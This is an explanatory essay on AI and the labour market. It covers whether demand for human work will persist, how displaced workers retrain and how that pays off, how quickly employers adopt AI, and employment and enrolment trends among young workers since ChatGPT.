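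Albrecht argues that demand for human labour is unlikely to disappear, because money saved on automated products has to go somewhere. For labour demand to reach zero, no purchase could involve a person at any point, including making, transporting or selling the product. Suppose that AI eliminates human labour from 85% of the economy, and that wages make up at least 30% of the cost of everything else. The labour share is then at least

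0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5%.

This is a lower bound only if customers keep spending 15% of their money on such things, and the calculation includes no reason to expect that they would. A labour share of 4.5% would also be very low. If the share fell to that level from 60%, the economy would have to become more than 13 times as large to keep total wages the same. Most of the surviving work on Albrecht's list, such as elder care, surgery, live performance and skilled trades, is also very different from accounting or programming.

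Albrecht also notes that industries that use a lot of software pay 67% of their value added to workers, compared with 55% in those that use the least, so heavy software use is compatible with a high labour share. But industries that buy a lot of software may simply be ones that employ many professionals, and until recently that software could not do most of the professionals' work.

Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, argues that people will keep buying human work. In *What will be scarce?*, he predicts growth in what he calls the relational sector, where the human involved is part of what the customer is buying. This sector includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and art. He reasons that people become richer in real terms as AI makes other things cheaper, and that richer households already spend disproportionately on this sector.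 Imas also cites Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per shop.

Imas and colleagues tested the preference for human work by asking people to bid for art prints. People valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy than when it was one of many, but the increase for an AI-made print was only 21%. This suggests that people see AI's products as easy to reproduce, even when they know there is only one copy.

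An art print is a favourable case, though, because buyers may care who made it. Few clients would pay extra for a tax return because a person had added up the figures. Some professional work does have a relational part. Imas suggests that patients might want a doctor to deliver a diagnosis and support them, even if AI did everything else. But if those tasks took up a tenth of the doctor's day, far fewer doctors would be needed for the same number of patients.

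Philip Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch, takes the opposing view in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He begins by showing how human work could come to dominate the economy. Suppose that a person's well-being is

10 × (1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*)),

where *K* is the quantity of AI-made goods and *L* the quantity of human services. AI-made goods can contribute up to ten times as much as human services. But the more of them people have, the less they will pay for another. If *L* stays at 1 while *K* rises from 1 to 10, the share of spending that goes to human services rises from 9% to 99%.

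Trammell thinks this is unlikely because it depends on AI continuing to produce more of the same goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend nearly everything on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and singers still get a tiny share of spending. In the example above, if the range of AI-made goods grows as fast as their quantity, so that people never tire of them, the share of spending on human services falls from 9% to 1% when *K* rises from 1 to 10.

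Human services would also have to compete for customers' time. A free concert still takes an evening, and people might prefer to spend it on much better entertainment made by AI. Other scarce things, such as land and natural beaches, could take a growing share of spending.

In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell says the two of them differ on whether the set of goods stays fixed or keeps expanding. If AI mainly makes existing goods cheaper, people have money left over for human services. If it also keeps inventing new things that people want just as much, much of that money goes to AI-made goods instead. In the interview with Patel, Imas agreed that the number of new uses for computing is the big question.

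Trammell and Imas disagree less about the next few decades than their conclusions suggest. Trammell is describing the very long run, and thinks that people's preference for services provided by humans will slow the fall in labour's share of income. Imas accepts that this share may fall, and mainly claims that such services will remain a substantial part of the economy. Neither view implies that wages must fall, because workers can still earn a good income from a small share of a much larger economy.

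History provides only weak evidence for either of their arguments. Comin and colleagues found that spending shifted towards services as countries grew richer, but most of those services needed people because no machine could provide them. We therefore can't infer from that shift how much customers would pay for a person when a machine was just as good. Trammell's Mongolian example has a similar problem, because people made most of the new goods that drew spending away from singers. Imas told Patel that economists lack the data to say which jobs customers would pay to have people do, and proposed asking customers what they would pay for the same service with and without a person doing each part of it.

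## Whether people can retrain fast enough

Even if AI leaves plenty of work for people, much of it will be in other occupations, and people need time to move into them. An occupation shrinks with the least disruption when workers retire and are not replaced. Suppose careers last 40 years and an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age. One-fortieth of the original workforce retires each year, so if employers stop hiring, the occupation halves in 20 years without anybody changing jobs. If it has to halve in five years, retirement covers only 12.5% of the original workforce, and another 37.5% have to leave mid-career.

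| Time taken to halve | Retire | Leave in mid-career |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 50% | 0% |
| 10 years | 25% | 25% |
| 5 years | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 2 years | 5% | 45% |

Some of these people would have left their occupation anyway. Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, found that only 29% of Swedish workers aged 25 to 36 in 1985 had the same occupation in 2013, so about 4% left each year. At that rate, retirement and ordinary moves would be enough to halve an occupation in ten years. If it halved in five years, about 20% of the original workforce would have to leave without having planned to.

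These calculations assume that employers hire nobody, which would protect current workers at the expense of young people. Something like this may have begun. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) find an employment gap in AI-exposed occupations for workers aged 22 to 25 but no comparable gap for experienced workers.

### Swedish workers in shrinking occupations

Edin and colleagues used records on 877,000 Swedes to study how workers fare when their occupation shrinks. They counted an occupation as declining if its American counterpart lost at least a quarter of its jobs between 1986 and 2016. They compared people who worked in declining occupations in 1985 with people in other occupations who were of the same sex, age, education, pay and region.

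By 2013, employment in the declining occupations had fallen by roughly a fifth to a third relative to other occupations. Yet the people who started in the declining occupations earned only about 5% less over the 28 years, or about 17 months' average pay. Compared with people in similar occupations and industries, they lost only 2%. Many had moved to other work, and some older workers retired slightly early.

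Workers whose earnings had been in the bottom third of their occupation did worse, losing 8–11% of their earnings and more than a year of employment. Edin and colleagues suggest that people who do badly in one occupation also tend to have poor prospects in others, so they take longer to find a new job.

These results are encouraging for incumbent workers, but the declines were slow. On the assumptions above, three-quarters of a workforce retires in 30 years, so employers could have cut a quarter of the jobs just by hiring less. The workers also differed from today's knowledge workers. About 60% of those in declining occupations worked in manufacturing, and only about 5% had been to college, compared with 13% of workers in other occupations. Edin and colleagues warn that professionals could lose more, because many have invested heavily in skills that are useful mainly in their own occupation.

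Sweden also spends a lot on helping displaced workers, which may have kept the losses down. But an earlier study by the same team found similarly modest average losses in the United States, with less precise estimates.

### Losing a job when the work has changed

An occupation can keep its size while the work changes so much that someone who loses a job in it can't get another. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) estimate that technological change explains 45% of the fall in American workers' earnings after they lose a job.

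The Stone Centre's *Technological change and the consequences of job loss* measured how much more often online job advertisements in each occupation asked for computer or software skills in 2017 than in 2007. It then compared this increase with the earnings of people who had been laid off. Earnings fell most for people from occupations where demand for these skills had grown most, and those who switched occupations account for this result. They seem to have lacked the skills their old occupation now required, and moved to lower-paid work that still used the skills they had.

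Architects, for example, had the largest increase in software requirements of any occupation. An architect who lost her job after twenty years at one firm might have found that other firms wanted experience with design software she had never used.

This evidence is closer to knowledge workers' situation than the Swedish study. In an online appendix (2022), Braxton and Taska show that the fastest-changing occupations mostly involved mental work and employed more graduates and older people. On average these occupations did not shrink, and their pay rose. So people who lose their jobs in an occupation may be unable to get back in even when its employment and pay are holding up. Braxton and Taska compare occupations, though, and those that adopted software fastest may have differed in other ways that made job loss more expensive.

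*Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern using patents. Labour-saving technologies predicted lower earnings for workers of all kinds. Technologies that make labour more useful raised employment and total wages in an occupation, but still predicted lower earnings for its older or highly paid workers, perhaps because their expertise was in the old way of doing the job. A tax adviser who knows the quirks of one research database loses that advantage when the firm replaces the database, even if the firm then hires more advisers.

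Most displaced workers find another job, but it often pays less. *Sources of displaced workers' long-term earnings losses* (Woodbury 2020) reports that people who lost jobs in the Great Recession lost earnings mainly because their hourly wages dropped and then recovered slowly, if at all. Working for a less generous employer explained only 11% of the loss. The rest seems to have come mostly from losing skills specific to the old job or a job that suited them unusually well.

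It is unclear whether education protects people from these losses. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) cites one study in which displaced graduates' wages fell by 20% and high school dropouts' wages by 3%, and another in which more educated workers lost less. The evidence on age is more consistent. Americans aged 55 to 64 who lose a job are 16 percentage points less likely to be working again than those aged 35 to 44. Older people are also less likely to retrain or move house.

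### What retraining has achieved

Some training programmes raise pay substantially, but the best evidence comes from people who were not knowledge workers. In the WorkAdvance trial, which began in 2011, researchers randomly assigned 2,564 low-income American adults to a training programme or a control group. Four organisations ran programmes for particular industries, including information technology, health care and manufacturing. Each programme combined a course lasting weeks or months with career advice, help finding a job, and support after participants started work.

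Katz, Roth and colleagues (2021) report in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* that people offered a place in a program earned 14% more than the control group in the second year and about 12% more six to seven years after assignment. Most of this lasting gain came from better-paid jobs, since the effect on employment had faded by then.

Per Scholas, which gave people in New York 15 weeks of training in information technology, did much better than the other organisations. According to Arnold Ventures' *Long-term follow-up of the WorkAdvance study*, its participants earned $38,404 in the sixth year, 20% more than the control group. The gains at the other three sites were smaller and could have been due to chance. Per Scholas cost about $4,500 more per person than the services the control group used, and raised earnings by almost $29,000 over five years.

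Random assignment makes it fairly certain that the programme caused these gains, but only for the sort of people it admitted. MDRC, which ran the trial, found that on average only one applicant in five was eligible and qualified. Applicants had to pass reading and arithmetic tests and attend interviews that probably discouraged the less motivated. Per Scholas also turned away people who were too well qualified. According to Social Programs That Work's *Per Scholas evidence summary*, Per Scholas looked for people who could complete the course but could not easily find a good job without it.

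A displaced accountant would probably not have got into the Per Scholas programme, and might not have gained much from it. The programme moved people with little access to office work into office jobs. An accountant already has a degree and professional contacts, and earning $38,404 would be a large pay cut. Many of the jobs Per Scholas trained people for are also knowledge work that AI may now automate.

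A trial of this kind also cannot show whether trainees took jobs that other people would have had. If 1,000 people train for 500 vacancies, the trained may do better than the untrained, but 500 of them still will not get one of those jobs. Katz and colleagues cite a French experiment in which help with job searches mostly moved jobs from one person to another where unemployment was high, but not where it was low. Retraining would therefore help least if AI displaced many workers at once while few employers were hiring, which is the situation people fear most.

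Trade Adjustment Assistance, a large American programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade, is a better guide to people displaced in mid-career. It offered retraining and longer unemployment benefits. Government investigators decided which groups of workers qualified, and some were more lenient than others. Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2022) uses this as a natural experiment, because the assignment of cases to investigators was nearly random.

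Among 300,000 workers, those who got help because of a lenient investigator earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years, both because they were more likely to work and because their pay was higher. But the annual gain had disappeared by the end of the ten years.

Earlier studies were much less favourable. The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, which argues for ending the programme, cites a 2012 evaluation and three earlier ones that found the programme ineffective. Those studies compared participants with workers who resembled them. If people with worse prospects were more likely to sign up, the programme would have looked less effective than it was. Hyman's method largely avoids that problem, but it applies only to cases on which investigators might have disagreed.

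*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) examines 1.9 million periods of government-funded training between 2012 and 2024. It matches trainees with similar people who asked for help but received only job-search assistance. Trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI gained about $900 a quarter before 2020 and $2,900 a quarter in 2022–2024. Most of the improvement came from moving to less exposed occupations.

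That is a large gain, but matching is weaker evidence than random assignment, because people who choose training may be more determined in ways the records don't show. The Harvard Gazette (2025) reports that the most common exposed occupations among these trainees were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk. A cashier who learns to drive a lorry may well earn more, but a lawyer would have far fewer occupations to choose from that paid as much as law.

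Funding is also limited. The Chicago Fed's *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?* argued in 2005 that public programmes had too little money to make up for much of what displaced workers lose over the long run.

### Which exposed workers could manage a move

Manning and Aguirre estimated how well workers in 356 American occupations could cope with losing their jobs. They gave each occupation a score based on four things:

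- how much its workers have in savings they can easily spend, after subtracting unsecured debts;
- how closely their skills match those needed in other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones;
- how many jobs there are where they live;
- how many of them are 55 or older, which lowers the score.

They averaged the four measures and ranked the occupations from 0 to 100 on the result, which they call adaptive capacity. Secretaries score 14, meaning the average secretary is better placed to adapt than only 14% of American workers.

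| Occupation | AI exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web and digital interface designers | 68% | 100 | 111,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |
| Tax preparers | 62% | 30 | 74,000 |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29 | 53,000 |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |

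(The secretaries exclude legal, medical and executive ones.)

The quarter of workers most exposed to AI numbered 37.1 million. Of these, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-average adaptive capacity, and 6.1 million were in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity, mostly doing clerical and administrative work. Among the highly exposed, accountants, programmers and financial advisers had only moderate adaptive capacity, because their skills are specialised or many of them are older.

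Savings help people get through unemployment but may not help them find a better job. Manning and Aguirre cite a study in which severance pay worth two months' earnings let people search for longer but did not raise their later wages. The relatively high scores of many professionals therefore partly reflect an ability to withstand job loss.

The measure of skills has a more serious limitation. A financial analyst scores well partly because many other office jobs need similar skills, but those skills won't help the analyst find another job if AI can do the similar jobs too. A secretary has the same problem and less money to live on than the analyst. Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that highly transferable skills could lose much of their value if AI made those skills redundant across many occupations. Their score is better suited to cases where AI displaces workers from a few occupations at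 a time.

### When the new skill expires

Suppose that retraining costs $60,000, including the pay lost while studying, and raises pay by $15,000 in the first year afterwards. If that gain lasted, the course would pay for itself in four years. But the gain may shrink as other people train or AI learns the skill. If it halves every *h* years, the total gain over a long career is

$15,000 / (1 − 0.5^(1/*h*)).

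If the gain halves every two years, it totals about $51,000 and the course never pays for itself. If it halves every five years, it totals about $116,000 and the worker breaks even in the sixth year. The course pays for itself only if the gain takes longer than about 2.4 years to halve. These figures ignore interest, which would make the course a worse investment.

A slow course does worse still, because the skill can lose value while people are learning it.

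| Gain halves every | Total gain if the decline starts on graduation | Total gain if it starts two years earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $51,000 | $26,000 |
| 5 years | $116,000 | $88,000 |

Age also matters, as it did for men leaving farming. In the more favourable case, someone who retires five years after graduating collects only half of the $116,000, slightly less than the cost of the course.

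Technical skills lost value quickly even before generative AI. The economists David Deming and Kadeem Noray reported in 2020 that graduates in subjects such as computer science and engineering start with a large pay advantage that shrinks rapidly. They argued that experience is worth less in fast-changing occupations because some of what people learned goes out of date. Graduates also tended to leave those occupations as they got older.

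Studies give mixed evidence on how long the earnings gains from retraining last. Those from Trade Adjustment Assistance faded within ten years, while those from Per Scholas lasted at least six. The Per Scholas gains may have lasted partly because the program kept changing what it taught. In the early 2000s it taught people to repair and refurbish computers, and by the 2010s it taught a wider range of technical skills that employers wanted. The course was also cheap enough to pay off even if the gains had faded much faster. A gain that started at about $6,300 a year and halved every two years would still total $21,000, and the course costs roughly $8,000 in today's money.

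When skills go out of date quickly, short, cheap courses make more sense than long ones. But many of the occupations that seem hardest for AI to take over, such as nursing or electrical work, take years to learn. A displaced worker may have to choose between a short course in something AI could soon do and a long one they can't afford without a salary.

### How long employers take

How long workers have to retrain depends on when their employers adopt AI, which can be long after AI becomes able to do their work. If AI can do a payroll clerk's job today, but the clerk's employer takes three years to buy it and another five to reorganise the office, the clerk has up to eight years to prepare. A clerk whose employer installs the same software next month may have almost no time.

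AI has been improving very quickly. Chicago Booth professor Sanjog Misra said in a talk reported by the school that people were talking to AI in January 2025, were thinking with it by the end of that year, and began giving it work to do by itself in early 2026. Misra and Erik Hurst thought that policy probably could not keep up.

AI adoption has been slower. An analysis by Brookings, a Washington think tank, cites a Census Bureau survey from around the start of 2026 in which fewer than one in five American firms used AI at all. Fewer still used it directly to produce goods or services. Over the previous three years, the mix of occupations in the United States had changed at about the same pace as after the arrival of commercial computers in 1984 and the commercial internet in 1996. It had changed faster in the 1940s and 1950s.

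The figure for firms understates how many people were using AI, because it counts every firm equally, whatever its size. Manning and Aguirre cite a survey in which 38% of American workers used language models in December 2025, up from 30% a year earlier, and other surveys that put AI use among programmers at 84–97%. Knowledge workers are much more likely than the average worker to use AI, so they will probably have less time to retrain than the national figures suggest.

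Using a tool is also easier than reorganising around it. A firm might give every accountant an AI assistant in a week but take years to decide who checks its work, rewrite its contracts and merge departments. Agrawal and colleagues find that shortages of managerial and coordination skills, as well as technical skills, slow the spread of new technology. These delays give workers time to retrain.

Counting on the delays to last would be risky. Most offices can use AI through computers they already have, so employers don't have to rebuild anything as factories did for electricity. AI that can plan and carry out projects might also help firms adopt it. Slow adoption protects an established firm's staff only while the firm keeps its customers. A new accountancy firm that starts with AI and six employees could take clients from a firm of sixty that hasn't adopted AI.

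People choosing what to learn have to consider what AI can do as well as how quickly employers adopt it. If an employer is slow to adopt AI, a payroll clerk can safely stay for several years in a job that AI could already do. But it would be a mistake for the clerk to spend two years training for another such job, because it would stay open only while employers were slow to adopt AI. Slow adoption can also mislead students, since vacancies and pay look normal until employers change how they work.

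### Whether AI tutors could shorten training

AI could also help people retrain. A good tutor can explain something in several ways, notice where a student is stuck and skip what the student already knows, but few displaced workers can afford one. An AI tutor could do much of this cheaply and at any hour, so people could study while still working. In the example above, cutting the cost from $60,000 to $45,000 would make the course worthwhile even if the gain in pay halved every two years.

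How much time a tutor saves depends on how much of the training is study. Suppose a two-year nursing course is half study and half supervised work with patients. A tutor that doubled the speed of study would shorten the course to 18 months, and even a perfect one could not get it below a year, because the supervised work would still take that long. Licensing rules may also require a fixed number of hours, however quickly a student learns.

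Getting hired takes time too. The organisations in the WorkAdvance trial persuaded employers to consider people they would normally have rejected. Two of the organisations first tried placing people in jobs before training them, then switched to more training at the start. Katz and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that training mattered and that help with finding a job was not enough. An AI tutor could provide some of the training, but a displaced lawyer of fifty would still need a hospital or a building firm to hire them as a beginner.

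Faster learning would also bring newcomers in sooner, so any extra pay would disappear faster. AI is likely to teach bookkeeping or programming better than house wiring, because it can demonstrate the work and check the answers. But employers may soon stop needing people for the skills it can teach fastest.

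## Jobs and career choices since ChatGPT

Economists now have nearly four years of employment data from the period since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They have found no mass displacement of knowledge workers. But fewer young people now work in the occupations most exposed to AI, and economists disagree about how much of this decline AI caused.

### Fewer young people in exposed occupations

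Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure. The firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed group rose by about 4%. The differences were much larger among workers aged 22 to 25, whose employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (890 workers instead of 1,100 for every 1,000 at the start).

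A year earlier, the same calculation gave 15%. (The first version of the study, in August 2025, became known for a figure of 13%. That came from a statistical model that allowed for changes in each firm's overall hiring, so it is not comparable with the 19%.)

Older workers in the same occupations did not fall behind. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly updates show large falls in the number of young software developers and customer service representatives, and growth in the number of older ones. *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs* (Smith, 2026) points out that software developers make up a rising share of American employment. The growth in older developers explains how this can happen even though fewer young people are becoming developers.

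Employers reduced the number of young workers by hiring fewer of them. Young people in jobs exposed to AI became less likely to leave or lose those jobs after 2022, the opposite of what one would expect if firms were dismissing them.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report that also points to hiring, by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former US commerce secretary. Its researchers estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the trend from 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000, or 2%, since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The ADP figures look better partly because they cover only firms that survived the whole period, which tend to grow faster than average. The 1.5 million estimate is fragile because the fourteen-year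 trend might have ended without AI.

Pay has changed much less than employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no obvious relationship between AI exposure and the starting pay of young recruits. But their data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid jobs exposed to AI, and firms may be slow to lower salaries.

Employment also seems to depend on how people use AI in an occupation. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude, its AI model, by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with Claude. In occupations where the share of handed-over tasks was one standard deviation higher, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew by about 10 percentage points less. This relationship weakens steadily with age. In occupations where people mostly worked together with Claude, employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster. This is roughly what one would expect if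 AI substituted for beginners and complemented some experienced workers.

### The dispute over interest rates

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. According to Brookings, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that job advertisements in AI-exposed occupations began to decline in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Morgan Frank and colleagues found a similar pattern. Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that higher interest rates fit this timing better than AI does. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, adds that AI was very limited in 2022, so it would be surprising if it had cut hiring straight away.

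Higher interest rates could also explain why young people did worse than their older colleagues. When borrowing becomes expensive, a firm may stop expanding and freeze hiring, which keeps out new graduates but leaves existing staff in their jobs. However, higher rates alone do not explain why young people did worse in exposed occupations than in others.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues responded by comparing occupations that were similar in other ways. The table shows how much slower employment growth was for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. This comparison uses firms with records going back to 2018.

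| Differences between occupations that the estimate allows for | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| None | 18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Remote work | 15 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9 |
| All three | 8 (could be due to chance) |

Allowing for interest rates makes no difference because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction jobs, tend to have little exposure to AI. But the measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects effects on goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the damage that higher rates did to software or consulting firms.

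The timing since 2022 is better evidence that interest rates are not the whole explanation. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, when much office work could continue from home. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations had risen about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. This relative employment has since fallen about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the pandemic gain, returning the gap to its 2018–2019 level by late 2022. The other 17 came later, and the fall continued after interest rates had stabilised and begun to come down.

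Education is a harder problem, because controlling for it halves the gap. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so it is difficult to separate AI exposure from education. If jobs for graduates declined for some other reason, such as poor schooling during the pandemic, AI's effect is smaller than 18 points. But AI may be particularly good at the written, standardised knowledge that degrees teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect.

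Both sides may be right about different years. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that, with the broadest set of controls, the declines in exposed occupations become statistically significant only in 2024, and it attributes earlier declines mostly to causes other than AI. By then, AI was much more capable and more firms were using it. But the exact date is uncertain. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen acknowledge that estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to technical choices.

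Remote work remains a serious rival to AI as an explanation for weaker hiring of beginners. Beginners learn more slowly when their colleagues are at home, which makes them less valuable to employers. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and hiring weakened considerably once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis on the ADP data and found that AI exposure still mattered. They also found that employment of young people grew more slowly in exposed jobs that can't be done remotely, such as bank teller and receptionist.

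SIEPR cites a study that also found less hiring of young people in AI-exposed jobs in Britain. The decline began in 2022, which raises the same question about timing.

### Whether young people found other work

Dial telephones cut the number of young operators by at least half, far more than the 11% fall since 2022 in young people's jobs exposed to AI. Yet young women remained about as likely to have a job as before. So a fall in the number of young software developers does not show that young people are worse off. That depends on whether the people who would have become developers found comparable work elsewhere.

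In the payroll data, the two most exposed groups of occupations employed 57% of workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022. Of every 1,000 young workers, 570 were in exposed jobs and 430 in less exposed ones. Employment then fell 11% in the exposed jobs and grew 10% in the less exposed ones, a loss of about 63 jobs and a gain of 43, which left about 980. Growth in less exposed work made up for roughly two-thirds of the loss.

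That is less complete than the replacement of operator jobs seems to have been, but the comparison is rough. Some of the growth in other jobs would have happened anyway. The data also omit anyone who joined a firm outside the sample, including any new firm. They don't track people from college into work, so they can't show who took the 43 jobs.

A government survey suggests that young people may have found more office work than payroll data show. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their ADP payroll figures for 2022 to 2024 with the American Community Survey, which covers all kinds of employers. In the survey, young people's employment grew only 2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. In the ADP data, the gap was 13 points.

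The two sources agree closely on professional services, information and finance, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They disagree mostly about education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing about 25 points faster in the most exposed occupations. Some young people who could not get office jobs at consulting or software firms may have found them in hospitals, schools and government. But about half of the 25 points disappears when the researchers count survey respondents without the Census Bureau's recently revised weights.

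Unemployment figures are fairly reassuring. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked at June, July and August 2026, when many new graduates were searching for work. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but did not meet the official definition of unemployment added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either. However, they found some evidence that unemployment was higher where remote work was more available.

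SIEPR reports that the unemployment rate for recent graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. These findings are compatible if the rate rose gradually, because earlier summers would then already include much of the increase.

A low unemployment rate also doesn't mean that graduates have found comparable work, because a trained programmer who waits tables counts as employed. AI can do little of a home health aide's work, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds that employment in that job has grown most among those aged 22 to 25. This resembles the shift of teenagers into restaurant work when telephone exchanges stopped hiring them. Home health aides earn far less than programmers, but nobody has shown that the new aides would otherwise have become programmers.

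Incumbent workers lost most when cities automated their telephone exchanges, but the evidence so far suggests they are faring better under AI. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth, according to SIEPR. SIEPR also describes a large Danish study that linked workers' use of AI to data on their employers. AI had changed how people spent their time at work, but had not yet affected their employment, hours or earnings.

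One reason for the difference may be that AI has so far taken over only some of the tasks in most exposed jobs, whereas the dial replaced nearly everything a local operator did. A firm that needs slightly fewer people can hire less instead of dismissing staff, which protects current employees but leaves fewer openings for young people.

Some weak signs of trouble for older workers have already appeared. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘It’s not going away’* that employment of workers aged 31 to 34 fell by 1.7% in the year to April 2026. Smaller intakes of graduates since ChatGPT can't explain this fall, because these workers were at least 27 when it appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that workers up to age 30 have fallen behind in exposed occupations that employ few graduates. They also cite suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs in California.

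### What students are choosing

Fewer American students are choosing computer science. Enrolment in computer and information sciences at four-year colleges fell by more than 8% between spring 2025 and spring 2026, according to ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026). Bensen's *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?* (2026) reports that Stanford awarded 70 fewer bachelor's degrees in the subject in 2026 than in 2025, a fall of almost 14%.

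The decline follows a long boom. MarketWatch (2026) reports that computer science undergraduates at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell 17% in a single year to 555, still nearly twice the 2015 number. The fall may be steeper among students who chose their subject recently. Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 computer science majors in its final year and 34 in the year below.

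These figures overstate how far students are turning away from computing, because many now learn some of it alongside another subject. ABC News describes a psychology student in Virginia with no coding background who is taking a minor in AI to help her get into graduate school. Northwestern University has fewer new computer science majors, but the department teaches so many students from other subjects that it wants to hire three more professors. A psychologist who understands AI depends less on the demand for programmers than someone with only a programming degree.

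Evidence of a move into skilled trades is weaker. Enrolment at community colleges, which teach many practical occupations, rose by 3.1% in spring 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Final Spring Enrollment Trends* (2026). In the autumn they were the only kind of college that grew, while total enrolment hardly changed, according to the centre's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). But community colleges also prepare students for university and are cheaper than most alternatives, so their growth does not necessarily mean that more students are training for trades.

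Enrolment in master's programmes has fallen. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) lists high costs, limits on federal loans and uncertainty about AI in technology fields among the factors changing enrolment. High costs and loan limits would discourage students even if AI did not exist.

Students leaving computer science do not seem to be responding to lower salaries. After ChatGPT appeared, the base pay of software developers aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster than that of older developers, though the difference later narrowed. Young developers' pay may have grown faster because firms stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners, but students looking at pay alone would still have seen little reason to leave.

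The chance of getting a job is a more likely reason for the fall in enrolment. Suppose that programming pays $80,000 and graduates who can't find a programming job earn $50,000 elsewhere. If 90% of graduates get programming jobs, they earn $77,000 on average. If only 50% do, the average falls to $65,000, even though programmers' salaries haven't changed. Enrolment did fall as developer vacancies dropped, but students were also hearing constant predictions about AI, so we can't tell how much each mattered.

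Students who respond to vacancies may still mistime their choice. SIEPR reports that advertisements for software developers grew faster than those for other occupations in the year to July 2026. If this faster growth lasts and includes junior jobs, the smaller classes now starting computer science could graduate into a shortage of developers, as in the cobweb model. If the new vacancies are mostly for experienced developers, they will help students little.

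Following forecasts about AI has its own risks. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than they could within five or perhaps ten years. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists, according to Chicago Booth Review. Hinton was largely right that AI would become useful in medical imaging, and American regulators have cleared more than 500 AI products for it. But radiologists also check scans against patients' histories, decide what is urgent and take responsibility for reports. Demand for scans also grew as the population aged.

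A medical student who took Hinton's advice would have missed a good career, so students need to know more than whether AI can do an occupation's best-known task. Today's forecasts may still be right, since AI can now do many more kinds of work than the image-recognition systems of 2016 could.

### How beginners become experts

Junior staff produce useful work, and they also learn from it. An accountant who has checked hundreds of ordinary accounts gets better at noticing an unusual one. If AI does the ordinary work, firms may stop hiring beginners and later have too few experts.

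In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), Jason Furman compares two jobs he held at the White House Council of Economic Advisers. As a junior staff member under President Clinton, he tracked economic data, wrote short memos and helped with speeches. He thinks AI, directed by senior economists, could now do 95% of that job. As chair under President Obama, he spent most of his time briefing the president, testifying to Congress and persuading people, which he thinks AI can't do.

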